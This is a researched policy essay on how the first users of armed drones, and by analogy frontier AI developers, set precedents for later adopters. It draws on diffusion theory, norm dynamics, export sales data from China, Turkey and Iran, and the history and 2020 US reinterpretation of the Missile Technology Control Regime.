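# How early users of armed drones and frontier AI set the terms for those who follow

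## What it means for early conduct to become a template

An armed drone is a remotely piloted, reusable aircraft that carries weapons. The United States first fired missiles from one in combat in 2001. Over the next decade it used armed drones for targeted killing (a state's planned killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody) in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia, well away from its declared wars. Between 2011 and 2013, human rights lawyers, journalists and one senior White House official warned that these strikes were setting rules for every state that later acquired armed drones.

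The best-known form of the warning came from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, whose *Q&A* (2011) applied the American legal reasoning to other governments. The United States claimed a right to strike members of al-Qaeda outside any battlefield if the country they were in could not or would not deal with them. By the same reasoning, China might declare an activist from its Uighur minority, living in New York City, an "enemy combatant" and order a lethal strike there if the United States would not arrest the person. Russia might assert a right to poison someone in London whom it linked to Chechen militants. The examples mainly showed that the Obama administration had given no legal reason to distinguish its own strikes from killings it would condemn. The following July, Human Rights Watch (2012) put both cases to the British prime minister, David Cameron, and asked whether Britain thought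 the American policy lawful.

Others had the same worry. After Chinese companies showed 25 models of unmanned aircraft at an air show in Zhuhai, *Coming Soon* (Shane 2011) reported that the American near monopoly on armed drones was ending. It also posed a likelier version of the Uighur question by asking what the United States would say if China sent drones after Uighurs in Kazakhstan. *Growth in China's Drone Program* (2013) repeated the question. In *The Long-Term International Law Implications of Targeted Killing Practices* (2013), Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, and the lawyer Sarah Knuckey feared that other states would claim "the same expanded rights" to kill their enemies without having to account for it.

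In *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy*, a 2012 speech, Barack Obama's White House counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, called the United States the first nation to conduct drone strikes regularly in an armed conflict and acknowledged that "we are establishing precedents that other nations may follow" (Brennan, 2012). He concluded that other countries would learn to use drones carefully if the United States did. This assumes that they would copy American restraint as readily as they would treat American strikes as permission for their own.

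*The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports the military writer Max Boot's view that other countries were unlikely to follow American precedents at all. The article responds that powerful states do shape which standards others respect, as the United States did with human rights after 1945. There was little evidence for either view at the time.

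One early case supports Boot's view. In 2011 and 2012 Chinese police were hunting Naw Kham, a drug lord wanted for the murder of 13 Chinese sailors. The head of China's anti-narcotics bureau said that a plan had been proposed to hit his camp with a drone carrying 20 kilograms of TNT, according to a news report that the Peace Economy Project republished. China instead captured, tried and executed him, and Common Dreams (2013) quotes the same official's boast that the operation had not harmed "a single foreign citizen". This one case cannot settle what China would do about a political enemy. The United States itself went furthest in extending the American precedent to drug suspects. In September 2025 it struck a boat in the Caribbean and said that the people aboard were carrying drugs. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Threatens Wave of Targeted Killings with Caribbean Strike* (2025) called that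 "a dangerous precedent", nearly the words the organization had used in 2011.

### From three operators to dozens

A US Air Force crew fired the first Predator missile in combat over Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, as the Wilson Center's *Armed Drones Revolutionized Airpower* records. The first American drone killing beyond a conventional battlefield followed in Yemen on 3 November 2002, and Airwars' *'OK, fine. Shoot him.'* (2012) reconstructs the operation. Israel used armed drones in Gaza during the same decade but kept their use officially secret. Britain was the third early holder of armed drones.

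*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counts only those three states before 2011 and 18 more that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019. The monitoring group Drone Wars UK keeps a separate list, limited to larger, long-endurance aircraft. Its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) counted 22 known operators in May 2022, plus four states whose drones might not have been working. By March 2025 the group counted 48 operators, and its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) lists Romania, Rwanda, Kenya and the Maldives among the recent additions.

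These counts leave out one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on the target and work more like missiles. *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes fighting now dominated by very large numbers of cheap drones. Goxho (2026) argues that the spread of drones has overturned the assumption, common in Western capitals for two decades, that only Western states could wage remote warfare.

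An armed drone can watch one place for hours and then fire a guided missile at it without risking a crew on board. Identifying the person on the screen also takes informants, intercepted signals and analysts. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, said in an interview for Roberts's *When the Whole World Has Drones* that a single continuous patrol takes over 200 people.

### Owning the weapon and copying its use

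A first mover is the state or company that first puts a technology to a given use on a significant scale. A template is a first mover's practice, rule or justification that a later entrant adopts because the first mover had it. This causal link is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to prove.

The spread of drones alone does not meet that definition. Opinio Juris' *China's Drone Production* (2010), a post on an international law blog, argued that talk of an arms race set off by the United States or Israel was misguided because drones would spread whatever the early users did. The flight controls and communications were old or widely available, it noted, and civil aviation would want them too. Its argument about the hardware has held up well, but it does not address how new owners use their drones, which has varied widely. Horowitz and colleagues list Turkey striking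 the Kurdistan Workers' Party at home, Nigeria striking Boko Haram, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates striking in Yemen and Libya, and Azerbaijan destroying Armenian tanks and artillery. Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016) noted that Pakistan and Iraq had used theirs inside their own borders. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) reports that Albania's prime minister said its three Turkish drones would help the police until a threat to national security arose.

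Drone Wars UK found that, of the 22 known operators of armed drones in 2022, 11 had carried out strikes across a border and 9 within their own borders. At most 11 could therefore have followed the American example of killing suspects abroad, and that count includes strikes in ordinary wars between armies.

Similar conduct does not prove that a later user followed an earlier one's example, either. Israel was known for targeted killing before 2001, and Roberts points out that the United States' stated policy until that year was to oppose it. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States took up the practice. Israel's example may have made that easier, but it is also possible that any government with the same enemies and aircraft would have done the same.

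### How one government's choice reaches another

Political scientists call the general process diffusion. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say it occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence what a government decides. To show diffusion, a researcher has to rule out the possibility that each government responded to its own circumstances and would have acted the same way alone. The article describes four routes by which diffusion happens, and a later review, *Transnational diffusion*, sorts the research under the same four.

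Learning happens when someone else's experience changes a government's or company's beliefs about what works. A defence ministry learned if it watched Azerbaijan's drones in 2020 and decided that its own army needed some. An AI developer learns when it sees a rival release a model for anyone to download, notices no disaster, and lowers its estimate of the risk. The lesson can be wrong. One article in the symposium found that rich countries acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped growth and largely ignored evidence that it did not.

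Under competition, an early choice changes what others stand to gain or lose, whatever they believe about its merits. An arms exporter relaxes its rules because a rival is taking its customers, or an AI developer shortens its testing because a competitor is about to launch. Simmons and her co-authors expect choices to spread this way between near equals, and most effectively where those who don't respond soon suffer losses.

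Emulation does not require evidence that a practice works. A government may buy armed drones because a modern air force is supposed to have them, and a new AI developer may publish a safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) because serious developers have one. This kind of copying can be superficial. Many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones.

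The last route is coercion, in which a stronger party changes a weaker one's incentives. For example, a supplier sells drones only to buyers who accept its conditions on their use, or a government refuses contracts to any AI company that will not sign an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose. In a softer form, everyone else settles on a powerful state's standard without being threatened, because it has become the obvious choice.

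Each route leaves different traces. Under coercion, the states most dependent on the strong party should adopt its preferred policy first. Under competition, the closest rivals should adopt first, and under learning, adoption should follow visible success. Under emulation, policies should spread along professional, cultural or linguistic ties even when the results are poor. Simmons and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, as when a lender attaches conditions to a loan and also persuades the borrower that they are wise. Their evidence comes from taxes, investment treaties, public payrolls and elections, which are recorded every year in many countries. Targeted killings are few and often secret, so the same tests will be less precise for drones.

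### Norms and customary law

The people who warned about precedent feared a change in what states in general regard as acceptable, not just one government copying another. The standard account of such changes is *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity and divides its life into three stages. In the first, committed promoters called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states one at a time. If they persuade enough states, a norm cascade begins, in which others adopt the norm quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to conform, gain legitimacy or protect their standing. In the last stage, people stop arguing about the norm because they take it for granted.

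It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote, but about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely cascades, or spreads rapidly, until roughly a third of all states have accepted it. They also suggest that some states' acceptance matters more than others', especially when a state's refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. Still, a great power's refusal need not stop a cascade. The United States declined to support the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel land mines, but the ban spread rapidly anyway.

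Most of this research concerns norms that restrain governments, but a norm can also permit violence. *Not completely the new normal*, a 2017 article on targeted killing, casts the United States as the norm entrepreneur and Human Rights Watch as the organisation trying to stop it. It argues that the killing of Osama bin Laden in May 2011 gave Washington an opening, but that a norm in favour of targeted killing had still not emerged six years later. The article usefully holds that a practice starts to become a norm when it gains supporters other than its original promoter. Owning armed drones does not amount to such support. The 48 countries that operated them in 2025 are about a quarter of the UN's 193 members, and most of them have never said that they accept killing suspects abroad.

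What states say is therefore evidence of norms, because they feel no need to justify their conduct where no norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that when the United States explained why it had to keep land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised the new norm against them.

Law adds a stricter test. Much of international law is customary, which means it arises from what states do rather than from treaties. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, require a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. Acceptance as law means that states follow the practice from a sense of legal right or obligation, not just habit. Silence from other states can count as acceptance if they were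 in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming can remain exempt from it. By this test, the CIA's unacknowledged strikes in Pakistan were a weak basis for new law, because a government can hardly claim a right to an act it will not admit. Brennan's speech was a stronger basis because it claimed that right publicly.

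### Why the question returns with frontier AI

A frontier AI developer trains models that are among the most capable of their time. The first movers are mainly companies, most prominently OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though the US government also matters as their regulator and a large customer. The question about drones also applies to these companies because they, too, acted before most governments had written rules for them. They chose which dangers to test for, which models to release and which military uses to accept, and later developers entered a field where those choices already looked normal.

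Companies' conduct can become law in fewer ways than states' conduct can. The International Law Commission holds that the conduct of actors other than states and international organisations does not itself create customary international law. Even a widely copied safety framework becomes law only if governments write it into statutes, treaties or contracts, or adopt it as their own practice.

Open-weight models have no close parallel among armed drones such as the Predator and Reaper. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The buyer of an armed drone still needs missiles, spare parts and training, and a supplier can attach conditions to all of them. A developer cannot recall parameters it has published, and anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away. The capability then spreads without any of the rules that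 governed the first mover's use of it.

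## How sales carried armed drones to new users

The United States had the most advanced armed drones, and many governments wanted to buy them. It refused nearly all of these governments because of how it interpreted the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary 1987 arrangement that limits exports of missiles and large drones. China, Turkey and Iran sold to them instead and decided what training to provide and what conditions to set, so most new holders never had to accept American terms.

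### China's entry into the market

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, built a dataset tracking countries from 1994 to 2019 to test what distinguished those that pursued or obtained armed drones from those that did not. Up to 2010, a country's type of government had no significant effect. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. The researchers attribute this change to a supply shock, in which China began exporting armed drones and so removed an obstacle for non-democracies that most democracies still faced. Terrorism and other security threats also mattered, and governments that sought international status were more likely to pursue armed drones, which is consistent with emulation.

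Purchase records support the supply explanation. Horowitz and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 countries that first obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019 bought them from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies when they bought them. In the same period, the United States exported armed drones only to France. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

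The timing alone would prove less, because demand among autocracies probably rose as well. Uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, and several governments that later bought Chinese drones were soon fighting rebels or jihadists. But buyers still needed a supplier willing to sell. In The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021), the London defence analyst Justin Bronk said that drones were an easy market for China because the technology was simpler than a fighter jet's and the main barrier had been the American refusal to export. This is supplier substitution, in which one supplier makes the sales that another refuses. The figures cannot show how many drones China would have sold if the United States had competed from the start.

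### Turkey's rise, and why the counts disagree

China's lead was short. According to the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Chinese sales peaked in 2014 and Turkey had overtaken China by 2021. All six countries that acquired their first military drones in 2022 bought Turkey's armed Bayraktar TB2. CNAS attributes this to short delivery times and good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The effect of publicity fits the learning route, in which buyers respond to a weapon's visible success.

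The dataset contains 633 transfers of military drones of every size, armed or not, between 1995 and September 2023. It includes sales, resales, leases and gifts. Africa received about two transfers a year before 2020 and nearly 13 a year afterwards. For armed drones, CNAS counts 69 sales by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent.

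Those percentages are shares of sales by only three countries. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) gives 65 per cent as Turkey's share of the entire military drone market, but the CNAS figure does not support that. The CNAS figure leaves out Israel, Iran and all unarmed drones, and it counts a sale of two aircraft the same as a sale of fifty. A separate count by Drone Wars UK does confirm Turkey's importance. Of the 48 states operating armed drones in March 2025, 23 had first acquired them from Turkey, and Turkey had sold armed drones to another eight that already had some.

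The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps a public database of arms transfers, ranks the sellers differently. Its records for 2001 to 2023 contain 294 drone deals, of which Israel made 101 and the United States 82, well ahead of Turkey's 42 and China's 39. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, the database covers all military drones that weigh at least 150 kilograms, armed or unarmed, including those produced under licence. Israel had 39 customers, many of which bought surveillance aircraft. The United States ranks second for a similar reason, having sold unarmed drones to governments that it would not supply with armed ones. Of its 82 deals, 38 were with NATO allies.

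Counting aircraft instead of deals also gives a different picture. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a SIPRI figure of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries over about a decade. SIPRI also estimates the volume of all arms transfers, using a common unit based on what weapons cost to produce and how they perform. By that measure, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) puts the United States at 42 per cent of the world's major arms exports in 2021–25 and Iran, in 25th place, at 0.3 per cent.

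Yet Iran nearly matches the United States when exports are counted by individual drone and include one-way attack drones. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) uses SIPRI data to put the two countries' share of military drone exports at 86 per cent. A Greek news report, *ΗΠΑ και Ιράν ευθύνονται για το 86% των παγκόσμιων εξαγωγών στρατιωτικών drones* (Dimitratos, 2026), gives the underlying numbers. Between 2022 and 2025, the United States exported 7,592 drones, 95 per cent of them to Ukraine, and Iran exported 6,800, 99 per cent of them to Russia. In 2025 alone, Iran delivered 2,002 and the United States 402, after the Trump administration cut deliveries to Ukraine. The report gives the two countries' combined total as 16,822, but their separate figures add up to 14,392. That is 86 per cent of 16,822, so the larger number must be the world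 total.

One-way attack drones and loitering munitions, which circle before diving onto a target, made up 97 per cent of these exports, leaving only about 500 reusable aircraft. Turkey exported 381 drones to 28 countries in the same years. Most of its orders were for the reusable TB2, so it was probably the largest seller of armed drones in the sense used here. SIPRI's new figures are therefore compatible with the CNAS percentages.

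| Count | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and colleagues | Countries that first obtained armed drones, 2011–2019 | 11 of 18 bought from China; the United States supplied 1 |
| CNAS | Sales of armed drones by three countries, 2018–2023 | Turkey 65%, China 26%, United States 8% |
| Drone Wars UK | First supplier of states operating armed drones in March 2025 | Turkey, for 23 of 48 |
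| SIPRI database | Deals for larger drones, armed or unarmed, 2001–2023 | Israel 34%, United States 28%, Turkey 14%, China 13%, Iran 4% |
| SIPRI data reported by Dimitratos | Individual drones, including one-way types, 2022–2025 | United States 7,592, Iran 6,800, Germany 1,000, Poland 690, Turkey 381 |

The top three rows are the most useful for seeing who passed on the first movers' weapon, but every count misses secret deliveries. In Sudan's civil war, for example, George and colleagues could not identify who supplied the artillery and air defences they recorded for the rebel Rapid Support Forces. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) say in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that the United Arab Emirates gave the same force Chinese-made Wing Loong II drones.

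### What comes with the aircraft

In November 2019 the internationally recognised government of Libya was losing ground to General Khalifa Haftar's forces, which were advancing on Tripoli. Turkey agreed to supply TB2 drones in return for concessions on offshore oil and gas. It also sent Turkish pilots, training and equipment for jamming enemy electronics. The government drove back the assault and secured a ceasefire, but it had acquired a working drone force without first learning to run one, and it now depended on Turkey for equipment, instruction and ideas about how to fight with drones.

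Iraq also had foreign help. After a Chinese-made drone struck an Islamic State position in 2015, a video showed an adviser looking over the shoulders of senior Iraqi officers. The adviser was not American, according to The Wire China. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues from the case of China's sales to Nigeria that buyers obtain the aircraft, weapons and expertise together, and that "knowledge brokers" pass on the expertise. If so, buyers first learn drone warfare from the seller.

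Researchers sort drone exporters by what they want from the relationship with a buyer, using three types that SIPRI first devised for the whole arms trade. A hegemonic exporter sells to gain political influence, so it offers low prices, training and long maintenance contracts that make it costly for the buyer to switch suppliers. An industrial exporter wants revenue and a foothold in the buyer's industry. A restrictive exporter sells to a small circle of trusted allies and puts regional stability ahead of market share. Turkey and China behave mostly like the hegemonic type, as does Iran on a smaller scale. Israel is closest to the industrial type and the United States to the restrictive one.

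Follow-on deals broadly fit the idea that drone sales bring influence. Between 2001 and 2023, Turkey signed a training agreement within three years of 24 per cent of its drone deals, compared with 2 per cent for the United States. Turkey also sold electronic warfare equipment alongside or soon after 83 per cent of its drone deals. Israel accounted for more than half of joint-production agreements. However, the figures for training and joint production come from searches of news reports and articles, so they miss unannounced agreements. They also cannot show that the drones created the influence, because two governments may sign a drone deal and a training agreement because they were already close.

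Sellers can restrict how a buyer uses its drones. France at one point needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers, and Washington can cut off spare parts and ammunition to a customer that breaks its rules. China imposes fewer restrictions, according to Horowitz and colleagues, who quote a retired Chinese general, Xu Guangyu, calling it a selling point that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". Turkey has kept more control than its reputation for easy sales suggests. Its officials have described end-use agreements, location trackers and a "kill switch" in exported drones, meant to stop anyone from using the drones against Turkey or its interests.

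Pakistan bought Chinese drones from 2011 and then had to buy Chinese AR-1 missiles to arm some of them, although the missiles often failed. Dissatisfied, it turned to Turkey and acquired TB2s in 2021 and the larger Akinci in 2022. Its dependence on Chinese missiles had made switching expensive, but it could still switch once a second seller existed. Competition also weakens American conditions on sales, since a government that dislikes them can often buy elsewhere.

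### Buying a drone and being able to use it

Some scholars doubted that sales would spread drone warfare very far. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that industrial, organisational and infrastructural constraints would hold most states back. Buying the aircraft does not provide the large staff, satellite links and distant bases that support an American patrol. Michael Horowitz had set out a general version of this idea, which he called adoption capacity, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it.

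*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated drones. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) thought drones would rarely be "winning weapons" in wars between states because air defences could shoot them down, but they expected governments to keep using drones against terrorists and opponents at home.

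Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh was a hard test for that view. Azerbaijan had bought TB2s from Turkey, and Schwartz, Chin and Bartos credit these drones with destroying $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. Azerbaijan also converted Soviet-era crop dusters into drones and flew them as bait to make Armenia switch on its air defences and reveal their positions. Although it had only recently bought armed drones, Azerbaijan had worked out a method suited to its own war. Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* goes further and argues that armed drones played a dominant and perhaps decisive role in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

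It is hard to establish that the drones were decisive. Armenia's air defences were old, so the sceptics could fairly reply that drones win where nobody can shoot them down. The war in Libya also partly supports the sceptics, because Turkish pilots supplied the skill that the buyer lacked. But their argument assumed that each buyer had to build organisational capacity for itself, and Libya showed that a seller willing to send its own people can lend that capacity for the length of a war.

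The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo gives a less flattering picture of what buyers gain. In January 2024 the army used a drone strike to kill many members of the March 23 Movement, a rebel group, including its intelligence chief. The rebellion grew anyway. With help from Rwandan drone strikes, the rebels had taken the cities of Goma and Bukavu by early 2025. The Congolese army could find and kill a commander, as the United States had done many times elsewhere, but it could not turn the strike into a lasting advantage. (American strikes on commanders did not always end rebellions either.)

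Evidence from more countries is somewhat encouraging for buyers. In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive*, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 18 countries with armed drones between 2001 and 2019 and found significantly less terrorism where governments had drone programmes. They compared changes within each country and accounted for worldwide changes from year to year, but could not completely rule out that governments adopted other counterterrorism measures at the same time.

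Schwartz, Chin and Bartos cite conflict data showing that 16 states used drones of some kind in 2018 and 40 did in 2023. The number of armed groups that launched drone attacks rose from six to 91. Many of those groups did not need an arms dealer. Rebels in Myanmar, for example, have built drones with 3-D printers, parts from Chinese commercial models and advice from online chat rooms. According to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026), Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from small quadcopters during the 2016 fight for Mosul, and an American officer who served in Iraq at the time had never before needed to look up for the enemy.

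The sceptics were right that few buyers would reproduce the American system, with crews on one continent watching and killing individuals on another. But they underestimated how much a buyer could do without it. Tanks or rebel camps a few hundred kilometres away can be struck with fewer people, less intelligence and a cheaper aircraft. Horowitz's own view has moved in this direction. CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025) summarises an article he wrote with Lauren Kahn and Joshua Schwartz. The article calls recent Ukrainian and Israeli drone operations a turning point and stresses the power of cheap systems against traditional ones.

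### Copying the Shahed

One-way attack drones reduce the demands on the user still further, because the user doesn't have to recover the aircraft. Israel and others had developed such weapons by the late 1980s, but CNAS dates serious international interest to Azerbaijan's success with them in 2020. Iran then became a leading supplier. By early 2024, it had exported drones or drone technology to at least five countries and seven allied militias, according to USIP's *Iran's Drone Exports Worldwide*. Its best-known product is the Shahed-136, a long-range one-way attack drone.

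Russia began as a customer, buying drones from Iran after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 failed to bring a quick victory. Pieter Wezeman, a researcher at SIPRI, estimated in 2026 that Iran had supplied about 7,000 Shahed-136 drones. CNAS (2024) describes how Russia combined such drones with its more expensive missiles. The drones used up Ukraine's interceptors and revealed where its air defences were, which left the missiles a clearer path.

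Iran also helped Russia set up mass production in Russia, according to MCU Insights, a publication of the US Marine Corps University. Russia first copied the Shahed and later developed its own versions, using components from all over the world. Wezeman sees little sign that Russia still needs anything from Iran to make them. Turkey's customers, by contrast, must keep returning to it for compatible rockets and software upgrades. By helping Russia build the drones itself, Iran gave up most of the control that a supplier of finished weapons can keep.

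The United States later fielded a similar weapon. Robotics Press' *Russia-Iran Drone Technology Transfer Accelerates as Ukraine Battlefield Lessons Flow* describes LUCAS, a low-cost American attack drone, as a reverse-engineered Shahed-136, and dates the reverse engineering to 2026. The source is thin, referring to numbered "signals" instead of documents, so exactly how much LUCAS took from Iran's design remains uncertain. If the description is right, the United States, which pioneered armed drones, copied a design from Iran, which began using them later.

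Reverse engineering is also unusually good evidence of influence, because an engineer who takes apart a captured drone to build another has plainly used the original. In this case, the United States adopted a design and the idea of cheap weapons in large numbers. This does not show that it accepted Iran's or Russia's choice of targets, or their reasons for striking them.

Other manufacturers have entered the market. Ball, in *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan*, identifies a model used in attacks on Iran from at least 20 March 2026 as Emirati, and traces two more in Sudan to the United Arab Emirates. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* observes that better guidance, engines and warheads are making one-way drones more like short-range missiles. That makes them harder to regulate, even though the MTCR was created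 to control missiles.

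## How export restraint under the Missile Technology Control Regime held and gave way

The seven governments that wrote the rule behind the American refusals had nuclear missiles in mind. The United States opened talks with the rest of the G7 in 1982, and the group announced the MTCR in April 1987. A Pentagon working group set the threshold for its strictest controls, a payload of 500 kilograms carried 300 kilometres. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a history of the negotiations by Richard Speier that explains both numbers. A staff member at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state could build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The distance suited the Korean peninsula, the smallest theatre in which the group expected such missiles to appear. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology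 Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) instead traces the distance to the Soviet Scud missile, but neither explanation involves drones.

Alberque and Wright date the inclusion of drones to 1992, when members widened the regime to cover chemical and biological weapons and every unmanned vehicle that could deliver them. Manned aircraft stayed outside the regime, so a government could sell a fighter jet under its ordinary arms export policy, but a large drone with a much smaller bomb load counted as a missile.

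### What the rule asks of a seller

Drones and missiles above the threshold fall into Category I. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* call for "a strong presumption to deny" their sale, whatever its purpose. A government may approve a sale only on "rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding assurances about use and resale. For now, governments may not export factories that make Category I systems. Drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload fall into Category II, where exporting governments decide case by case with no general presumption against a sale.

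The guidelines leave every decision to the seller's "sole and sovereign judgement". Each member licenses its own exports, as the regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), explains, and nobody can penalise a member for making a sale. Under a "no undercut" policy, if one member refuses to export an item, the others are committed to refusing it too. This protects a cautious member from competitors inside the regime but not from those outside it.

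In practice, Washington came close to treating the presumption of denial as a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists only Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime, as having bought Category I drones from the United States. In *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, Wilson and Swope (2025) complain that the United States had turned the presumption into a policy of denial, and that neither its friends nor its rivals read the rule as strictly. If they are right, American restraint had failed to set a standard for other countries well before Washington abandoned it.

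### Which sellers the rule covers

The MTCR has 35 members, including Turkey but not China, Israel, Iran or the United Arab Emirates. E-International Relations wrongly calls China and Israel members. In *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, the Reuters journalists Stone and Catchpole group Turkey with China and Israel as rivals that often sell under lighter restrictions or none, which could leave a reader thinking that Turkey is outside the regime. China promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, and Israel says it adheres to them, but neither takes part in the members' decisions.

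Turkey's membership hardly limited sales of its most popular drone, the Bayraktar TB2. The TB2's advertised payload of about 150 kilograms puts it well below Category I, so Turkey could export it without overcoming the presumption of denial that applies to that category. The much larger American Reaper fell within Category I. The rule therefore restricted the United States more than any other member, because it had built the largest armed drones.

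Press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which belongs to the regime, as exporters of Category I drones. An Emirati official told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that the country needed no policy on exporting such drones because it neither made nor sold them.

### Attaching conditions to the sale

In February 2015 the Obama administration tried to set standards for how buyers used American drones. The State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) kept the presumption of denial and required every buyer of a military drone to accept four principles. Buyers had to follow international law, including human rights law where it applied, and use armed drones only where they had a lawful basis for force. They could not use drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. Where appropriate,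 they had to train their operators to reduce accidental harm. The administration said it set these terms because the United States, as the most active user of military drones, had an interest in seeing others use them lawfully.

This was the most direct attempt by a first mover to set the terms for later users, but it reached only the few governments Washington was willing to sell to. The Arms Control Association's *Exercising Restraint?* notes that the State Department released only a summary and kept the full policy secret, so other exporters could not have copied all of its rules.

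The administration next sought support abroad, and in October 2016 it published a joint declaration on the export and later use of armed drones, at first with 44 countries. *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reprints the text. The signatories agreed that international law applied to armed drones, that exporters should respect existing arms control norms and consider a buyer's record of keeping its international obligations, that voluntary reporting of exports was important, and that talks on standards should continue. The declaration left out the American ban on unlawful force against a buyer's own population and did not define "responsible" use. It also said that nothing in it should undermine any state's legitimate interest in making, exporting or acquiring armed drones.

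By August 2017 the declaration had 53 signatories, including the United States. *Mapping* (2018), by the British disarmament group Article 36, shows that 25 of them were members of the European Union. China, Israel, Turkey, Russia, France, India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates had not signed. Iraq, Jordan and Nigeria signed, although all three became customers for Chinese drones. The declaration placed duties mainly on exporters, so a buyer could sign, take on few obligations and keep buying from a seller that had not signed.

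Critics predicted most of this at the time. Lin-Greenberg (2016), in *New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation*, argued that buyers who could not meet the new principles would turn to Chinese or Israeli firms. Rachel Stohl, an arms trade specialist at the Stimson Center, said that the text did not set a high enough bar for responsible transfers and proper use (quoted in Jensen, 2016, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*). According to UNIDIR, some governments saw the declaration as a deal that a few like-minded states had settled in advance, which gave others little reason to join. A small group including the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands was still drafting more detailed standards in July 2018, but it was unclear whether they would publish them.

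In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the declaration had a norm entrepreneur and the support of roughly a quarter of the world's states, but it lacked the other main sellers, whose refusal would defeat its purpose.

### From a proposal to a reinterpretation

The Trump administration tried to change the export rule itself, giving the other members a paper on drones in 2017 and a formal proposal in March 2018. The proposal would have moved drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres per hour from Category I to Category II and left cruise missiles where they were. The speed limit was meant to separate slow surveillance and strike drones from aircraft that could deliver a nuclear weapon past air defences.

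Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, gives the official account in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He counts five meetings of technical experts, two full plenaries and two other formal meetings at which members discussed the idea. To win them over, the United States offered to lower the limit to 700 kilometres per hour, leaving a wider gap below the speed of known cruise missiles, and to keep stealthy drones in Category I. But members decide by consensus, and some held out. Ford hints that Russia was one of them when he complains that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could block any reform.

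On 24 July 2020 the United States made the change alone, returning to a limit of 800 kilometres per hour instead of the compromise it had offered other members. According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020), the decision covered the Predator and Reaper as well as the unarmed Global Hawk. Officials argued mainly that the 1987 threshold now restricted aircraft that posed little nuclear danger, and that it left the market to sellers outside the regime, especially China.

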